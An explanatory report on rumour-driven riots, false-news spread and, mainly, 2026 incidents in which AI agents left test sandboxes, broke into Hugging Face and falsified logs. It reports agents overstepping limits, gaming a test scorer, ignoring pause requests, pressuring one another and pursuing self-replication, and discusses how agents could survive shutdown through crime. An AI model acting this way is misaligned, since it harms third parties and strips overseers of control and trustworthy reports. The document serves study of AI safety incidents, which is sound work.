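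Police announced on the evening of the attack that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and the next day they said the name circulating online was wrong. English law restricts naming suspects under 18, so police could not release the real one. On the evening of 30 July, more than a day after the false name appeared, a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and injured more than 50 police officers.

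A judge allowed the media to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, on 1 August, but the worst rioting came afterwards. Over the weekend of 3 and 4 August, crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth. By then anyone could find out that the original story was false. The rumour probably helped to start the riots and determine their first target, while anger over immigration and the sight of other riots kept them going. The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no compelling evidence that any single group had planned the disorder.

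Policing did more to end the riots than correcting false claims did. Police forces made thousands of riot-trained officers available, and courts began to jail rioters within days. By 7 August, the threat of arrest had made joining a riot much riskier than it had been a week earlier. A list of immigration lawyers and advice centres had circulated on the messaging service Telegram, with a call to gather at them that day. The list spread fast enough that businesses boarded up their windows, but few rioters came, and thousands of counter-demonstrators filled the streets.

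### Do false stories spread faster than true ones?

Cases that end in violence or panic are unusual, so they are a poor guide to rumours in general. The best-known broader study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced how stories investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. It covered about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people took part. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it.

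False stories spread further and faster on Twitter than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, and they rarely reached more than 1,000. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, so nearly all false cascades stayed small. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the accounts that posted it. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so larger initial audiences don't explain the difference.

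The false stories also differed more from what users had recently seen, and they drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that human choices explained the difference in spread, but their data end in 2017, when automated accounts were much cruder than current AI agents.

Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, which could have biased the sample. To test this, the researchers had three students judge 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checker had examined, and the results were nearly the same. The study compares false rumours with true rumours, so it doesn't show that false stories spread faster than ordinary news reports, most of which nobody asks a fact-checker to verify.

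Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data and found that true and false cascades of the same size had almost the same shape. The original study had found that false stories passed through longer chains of people and spread more widely at each step, but any story that reaches many people has to do at least one of these. False stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones but to be more infectious, with each person who shares a story leading slightly more others to share it.

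A small difference in how infectious a story is can greatly change how far it spreads. If each person who shares a story leads an average of 0.90 others to share it, about 10 people share it on average before it dies out. At 0.95 the average is 20 people, and at 0.98 it is 50. At 1 or above, the story can keep spreading until it runs out of new people. This is why Juul and Ugander suggest that making false stories slightly less infectious may be enough to limit them, without any special method for breaking up long chains. WhatsApp's forwarding limit works on this principle.

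Measurements of chains of sharing are less certain than measurements of how many people shared a story. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed the story to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error is greater in larger cascades.

False rumours also last longer than true ones. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that false cascades on Twitter lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones. A correction published a day after a false rumour starts may therefore still reach some people before the rumour does.

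### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

A message can reach a large audience without changing what people do. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its posts in the eight months before the vote.

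Researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and collected posts from the accounts those users followed. They compared changes in each person's views and voting intentions with the number of Russian posts in that person's feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to those posts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or votes.

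The distribution of the posts helps to explain why. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who mostly already favoured Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Other political content also outnumbered the Russian posts. In the campaign's last month, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

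The estimates do not rule out a small effect. The best estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. The top of that range is close to Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. But the sample contained only Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so even a 0.78-point shift among them would mean a shift of less than 0.2 points across the electorate.

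Eady and colleagues also stress that they could see which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read, and that they could not assign exposure at random. They did not study Facebook or the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, damaging trust in elections, a kind of harm that builds up over years.

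### When online manipulation does fast harm

In the four fast cases, people already had something to fear, and many could act quickly. Correction was slow in India. In Southport, the police contradicted the rumour before the first riot, but the riot still happened. Cookson and colleagues found some misinformation in the tweets about SVB, but the main alarm was well founded, so depositors would still have had reason to withdraw their money if the false claims had been corrected.

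| Case | Time from message to first harm | Existing fear | Quick action | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | Seconds to minutes | Terrorism, eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing | Selling shares | Correction after five minutes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Hours | Loss of uninsured deposits | Transferring money | Closure by the regulator |
| India, 2018 | Often weeks of rumours, then minutes for a crowd to form | Harm to children, suspicion of strangers | Joining a local mob | Probably policing, with help from forwarding limits |
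| Southport, 2024 | About a day | Violence against children, anger over immigration | Joining a nearby riot | Policing and quick prison sentences |

The action required seems to determine how soon the harm can begin. A computer can sell shares in less than a second, while a riot requires people to travel to the same place. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) found a comparable pattern in 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, where trends that required more effort from each participant spread more slowly. People were also more likely to join in when staying out could hurt them socially. SVB depositors who stayed out of the bank run risked losing money, which made the pressure to join much stronger.

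Correcting a rumour does more to shorten the harm than to prevent it. AP responded about as fast as it could and the market still fell, but it recovered because traders could buy back what they had sold. Nobody could reverse the killings in India, so a correction there would have had to reach the crowd before it attacked.

The Russian campaign lacked most of these conditions. Voters had months to decide, heard far more from other sources and could act only once, on election day, so there was no early action for others to copy. Fast harm is therefore more likely to come from a panic over money or safety than from a sudden mass change of political opinion.

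Fraud can meet the same conditions even when it targets only one person. For example, a caller posing as a bank's security department tells a customer that thieves are emptying the account and that the customer must move the money now. The customer already fears fraud, can make the transfer in seconds and may learn the truth only after the money has gone.

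## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and tried to hide that they were cheating on the test. In the process, they broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face and spread through its systems over a weekend. People released the earlier worms and rumours, but nobody told these agents to attack anyone. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

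### Early signs, May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to keep each agent away from other agents and, for many tasks, from the internet. On 8 May, an agent could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents to upload it. Agents were soon finding such notes and writing their own, which turned the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, helped by information on the board.

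OpenAI staff saw several of these signs. Around 26 May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a security test called ExploitGym and saw that they were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it, and an investigation the next day found that the agents had taken it over.

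OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws the agents had used and cancelled the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its security tests. It had repaired the software, but it used the same model for the same kind of task.

### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed online and shared them on the board.

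Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's machines. Starting from that machine, agents gained administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together, in under 13 hours. OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

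METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Tampering could have spread the harm to anyone who downloaded them, much as the package worms of 2025 spread through trusted software.

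The attack largely subsided on 12 July. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used AI to pick out suspicious signals from its security data, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the intrusion. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

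Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes Hugging Face's guess that the agents ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Both possibilities suggest a person deliberately misusing AI. To the victim, an attack by uncontrolled agents can look just like a crime, so early reports of AI-driven break-ins may misclassify some incidents.

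OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July that activity, rather than the break-in at Hugging Face, triggered the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two cases were linked when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

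OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and announced its role on 21 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. They later found that one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) was still in use, and shut it down on 29 July.

The detection lag was 11 days counting from the internet access on 8 July, or 54 days counting from the first unauthorised access on 26 May. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first stole files. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it had ended, then took nine more days to shut down the last of the models, even though they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled.

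### Why the agents attacked

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through a specific vulnerability and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many of the 198 were probably impossible. METR reports that the test's creators think the intended vulnerability is no use in 30% to 40% of the target programs.

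*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face's systems partly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

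OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents cared more about understanding the scorer than about stealing answers. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test and were not seeking money or influence.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to take part, but most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and ran the code. Phone fraudsters also use borrowed authority and short deadlines to pressure their victims.

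OpenAI's training probably contributed to the attack. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed a training run used to develop the model and found that unauthorised communication and probing of its computer systems had both increased as training went on. If rewards for finishing tasks can produce this behaviour, other developers' models could learn it too, even if nobody intends it and the models don't seek power.

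### How the attack grew

Unlike a worm, the attacking agents did not need to copy themselves to grow in number, because OpenAI was supplying new ones as part of its tests. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, which implies a doubling time of about half an hour, close to that of the Code Red worm. But only 23 more posted in the next three hours. The big increases came on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more agents.

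Discoveries spread much faster. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one agent got into Hugging Face's files on the morning of 11 July. Participation passed 90% later that day. Unlike copies of a worm, which have a fixed set of exploits, the agents could try different approaches at the same time, and when one succeeded, hundreds of others could use what it had found within hours.

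On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the internal server. Anyone cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to stop the agents and also find what they stored and shared.

Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some crashed their own machines while experimenting. METR found it hard to tell how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much distracted them. But it concluded that together they reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

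### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says the agents ran without the safeguards on its public products because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do. It later found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had not applied its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning to these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

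The monitoring claim relies partly on hindsight, since it concerns the system OpenAI was running in late August, after the company had studied the incident for weeks. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

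The hundredfold reduction is more encouraging, though it would not guarantee safety at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. It is also weak evidence about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to match these abilities soon.

### How independent was the outside investigation?

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow window. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network,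 the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. A LessWrong forum user, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that this power, together with OpenAI's control over future access, meant that nobody should call the report independent. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where noted in the report.

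The limited scope matters more here than the redactions. METR checked its data by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But it could not check why OpenAI missed the early signs or why it took until 19 July to react, so the evidence on both points comes from OpenAI. The company's account is unflattering, which makes its admissions believable, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

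METR also had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch the model lying but can't rule it out. The overall timeline is still fairly reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own records, but the findings about what the attacking agents were trying to do are less certain.

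The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. METR's own investigation fell short of what it had proposed because it did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern.

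### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Reports from Anthropic suggest a broader pattern. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

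In one case on 18 July, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

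Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. OpenAI blames the same tendency for much of what happened in July. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

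Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during security tests built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Because Claude's authorisation was based on a false description, the four cases are weaker evidence of an agent knowingly exceeding its limits than the attack on Hugging Face.

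One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

The tests at the UK's AI Security Institute differed because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs. This is one of the few figures that can be read as a rate, but it applies to a single hard task with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

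The delays in these cases vary widely, and the victims' own monitoring made the biggest difference.

| Incident | Began | Who found out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days |
| Same break-in | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Philadelphia police, told on 7 October | 81 days |
| Claude's access to an outside system | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |

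### How common and how severe are such incidents?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July attack, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, an agent exceeded its task and did something to hide it. In five, the concealment could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The July attack came closer to defeating monitoring, since METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. All the examples it found, however, were small and obvious tests.

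The 44 cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, compared with three from OpenAI, but Anthropic may have more cases only because it publishes more. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

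All these incidents count as deviation by cost on the scale that Stix and colleagues developed, because the damage the companies have described is far below $1.4 billion. The false police tip fits that category well, since it caused little harm and ended by itself. The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because deviation is supposed to be easy to contain. Agents took over the internal server again after OpenAI had rebuilt it, and the company found the last active checkpoint three weeks after the agents first reached the internet in July. The Apollo team's chart cannot show an incident that costs little but is hard to end.

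OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and so did Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents had administrative access to a company that distributes AI models and data around the world. The attack did little harm in large part because they happened to use that access to search for clues about a test.

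## Can AI agents copy themselves and support themselves through crime?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, so the company could stop them by shutting down the models. An agent that had left its developer's machines would have to pay for other computers or steal them. By the end of 2026, AI agents had done many of the separate tasks this would require, mostly in laboratories. Nobody has publicly documented an uncontrolled agent that kept itself running this way.

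### What an agent would need in order to last

An agent can do damage for a weekend using only the computer it is already on, but it would need five things to last for months while people try to stop it.

| Need | What it involves | How crime could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computers that can run the model and its software | Break-ins to suitable machines | Few machines have powerful enough chips |
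| Coordination | Keeping many copies working towards one goal | Very little | Copies get in one another's way |
| Computing power and money | A steady supply of both | Stolen accounts, extortion, fraud | Identity checks and money laundering |
| Avoiding shutdown | Surviving the loss of some machines | Footholds in more places | Every copy leaves traces |
| Improvement | Adapting as defences change | Stolen data and computing power | Retraining a model is expensive |

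The main infrastructure an agent needs is chips. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and most computers don't have powerful enough ones. An agent could instead use a model on a company's servers, as ordinary customers do, but the company could then cut it off. A group of agents able to run long attacks independently might need tens or hundreds of data-centre GPUs. That number is falling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability drops by a factor of two to three each year.

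Copies of an agent have the same abilities but see different things, so they have to share what they find and avoid undoing one another's work. The agents in the July attack only partly managed this.

Copying itself helps an agent survive but also makes it easier to find. The weights of a leading model can take up more than a terabyte, so an agent in a hurry would find copying them slow and hard to hide. Each copy then uses electricity, network capacity and somebody's computing account.

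An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools using little compute, though a mistake could disable or expose it. Retraining could teach the model something new, but might take thousands of GPU-hours even for a model of moderate size.

A criminal who released an agent could meet some of these needs for it, for example by renting the first computers. An agent with no human backing would have to meet all five itself.

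### What crime could supply

A single stolen credential can serve several of these needs. It may give access to a company's network, to computing power the company pays for, and to files it would pay to keep secret. Criminals already hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and some steal access to AI services.

Access to stolen computing power tends not to last. A sudden rise in use can alert the provider, and the owner eventually sees the bill. An agent that ran on stolen accounts would have to keep replacing them, and each theft would give someone another chance to notice.

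Renting computers would be more stable, and a small model is cheap to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one GPU that can run a small open-weight agent at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, the roughly $140,000 that the WannaCry attackers collected would pay for eight years. A hundred of the more powerful chips would cost about $6,000 to $10,000 a day at the paper's prices, so a large group of agents would need a regular income.

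Receiving and spending money is the harder problem. American banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so it would have to use an account belonging to a person or a company. Digital currency is easier to hold because anyone can create a wallet without identification, but the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money usually check their customers' identities. Many digital currencies also have a public record of every payment, and police have become better at following these records.

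Criminals often get around these checks with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. An agent could try to recruit mules too, but any mule might steal the money, grow suspicious or talk to the police. Laundering can be fast. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours. But they had a state behind them and years of practice, which an uncontrolled agent would lack.

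An AI agent would face similar obstacles in earning money legally. North Korean workers have used AI to get remote jobs at more than 320 American companies and to do much of the work. They still needed accomplices in the United States to keep the employers' laptops running, so that the workers seemed to be in the country. An AI system called Truth Terminal did attract money openly. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000, and its holdings reached $1 million on paper after someone created a cryptocurrency linked to its posts. But Truth Terminal was a well-known art project, and few agents could count on donations from people who found them amusing.

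In RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by Black and colleagues, agents could navigate computing providers' websites but also struggled with identity checks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on most of the other tasks an agent would need to copy itself. Newer models are much more capable, so these results may understate what agents can now do, but better hacking skills do not give an agent a legal identity.

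### A worm that plans its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues showed that an AI-driven worm could run without relying on any company's servers. They built it around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. Each run lasted seven days, and nobody guided the worm.

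On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The paper gives the first result as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

Unlike older worms, which used the same few exploits everywhere, this one looked for whatever weakness each machine had. Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked up public information about them and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a newly published vulnerability within days would leave owners much less time to patch than Code Red, Slammer or WannaCry did.

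Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from errors in its own code. But when one copy failed, others could try again, so a failure usually delayed the attack rather than ending it. Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time. The researchers gave it ready-made tools for this step because the model made too many mistakes when it had to do everything itself.

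The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected most of its targets around the world in ten minutes. Each attack required hundreds of requests to the model, which took time and computing power. The number of copies grew at a roughly steady rate at first, then more slowly. This is surprising, since more copies should mean more attacks. With only 33 machines in the network, the copies may have run out of easy targets before growth could speed up.

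The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one vulnerability and could contact any other, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or security staff. An ordinary company is harder to attack, although some of its machines may be just as weak.

The main runs also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power, because all its copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed both the model and itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines in the main network represented computers with GPUs. In a real network with that mix, most copies would depend on a few machines to run the model. If defenders disconnected all of those machines and the attacker's own, the other copies could not plan.

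Guan and colleagues chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, so its activity was easy to recognise. A criminal would have no reason to make that choice. Several times, the worm changed its own code after an attempt failed. The researchers had expected that any safeguard inside a machine the worm controlled might fail, so they contained the worm from outside those machines.

### Copying a whole model to another computer

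Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research focused on the step that Guan and colleagues had tested separately. They told an agent to break into a prepared server and install a complete working copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered questions. In earlier experiments, the agent already had access to the second computer. In one of these, from 2025, a small Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time.

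Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The success rates below exclude attempts where the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 47 | 0% |
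| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Qwen agents copied themselves, and the smaller one needed only one GPU. The Claude and GPT agents did not fully self-replicate. Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights on their own systems, so Air and colleagues had the agents install a Qwen model instead. To copy itself, a Claude or GPT agent would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems.

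Most of the improvement between generations of Claude was in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights but rarely got the model to run. Claude Opus 4.6 was better mainly at installing software and getting it to run, which developers also train their models to do for ordinary customers.

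Refusals greatly affected the results for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 attempts, so its success rate was only 15% when refusals were counted as failures. The larger Qwen model refused in more than half of its attempts at the first server, though rewording the request often changed whether it refused.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented computer in Canada and gave it a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to a server in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the last copy was ready to continue.

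The chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those chances are independent, an agent with one attempt at each server would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. An agent that can retry has much better odds, as the worm in the 33-machine network showed, but every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to detect it.

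The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple vulnerability, no defences and a suitable GPU, and stored the credentials the agent needed where anyone who broke in would find them. The researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Defenders might detect the copying too late to limit its early growth. Copying the larger Qwen model moves about 119 gigabytes of data, which defenders could notice, but AI companies routinely transfer files of that size. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. An agent that needed an hour per copy could make many copies in that time if it kept finding targets. Some agents in the experiment downloaded the same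 public model from Hugging Face, without being prompted to, instead of transferring the weights from the first computer.

All these tests measured what agents could do when told to copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, although success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is only partly reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so unprompted, in order to pass a test. An agent with a long task might similarly copy itself so that it could finish the task even if someone tried to shut it down.

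Leading developers have nevertheless given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but a 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version removed it from the list of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so the ability no longer delays a model's release.

### Breaking into a well-defended network

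Both experiments used weak targets, so they don't show whether agents could break into a properly secured company. The AI Security Institute has tested this on simulated company networks. An attack on an early one, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

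The Last Ones represented a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists reviewed Zero Energy's security design and that the builders left no deliberate way in. An agent therefore had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

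On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had done so without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents in the July attack, failed every time.

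The attacks were fast and cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, an attacker could profit even if very few victims paid.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The mistake makes it hard to say how difficult Zero Energy was, but it matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided all three models had the same advantage.

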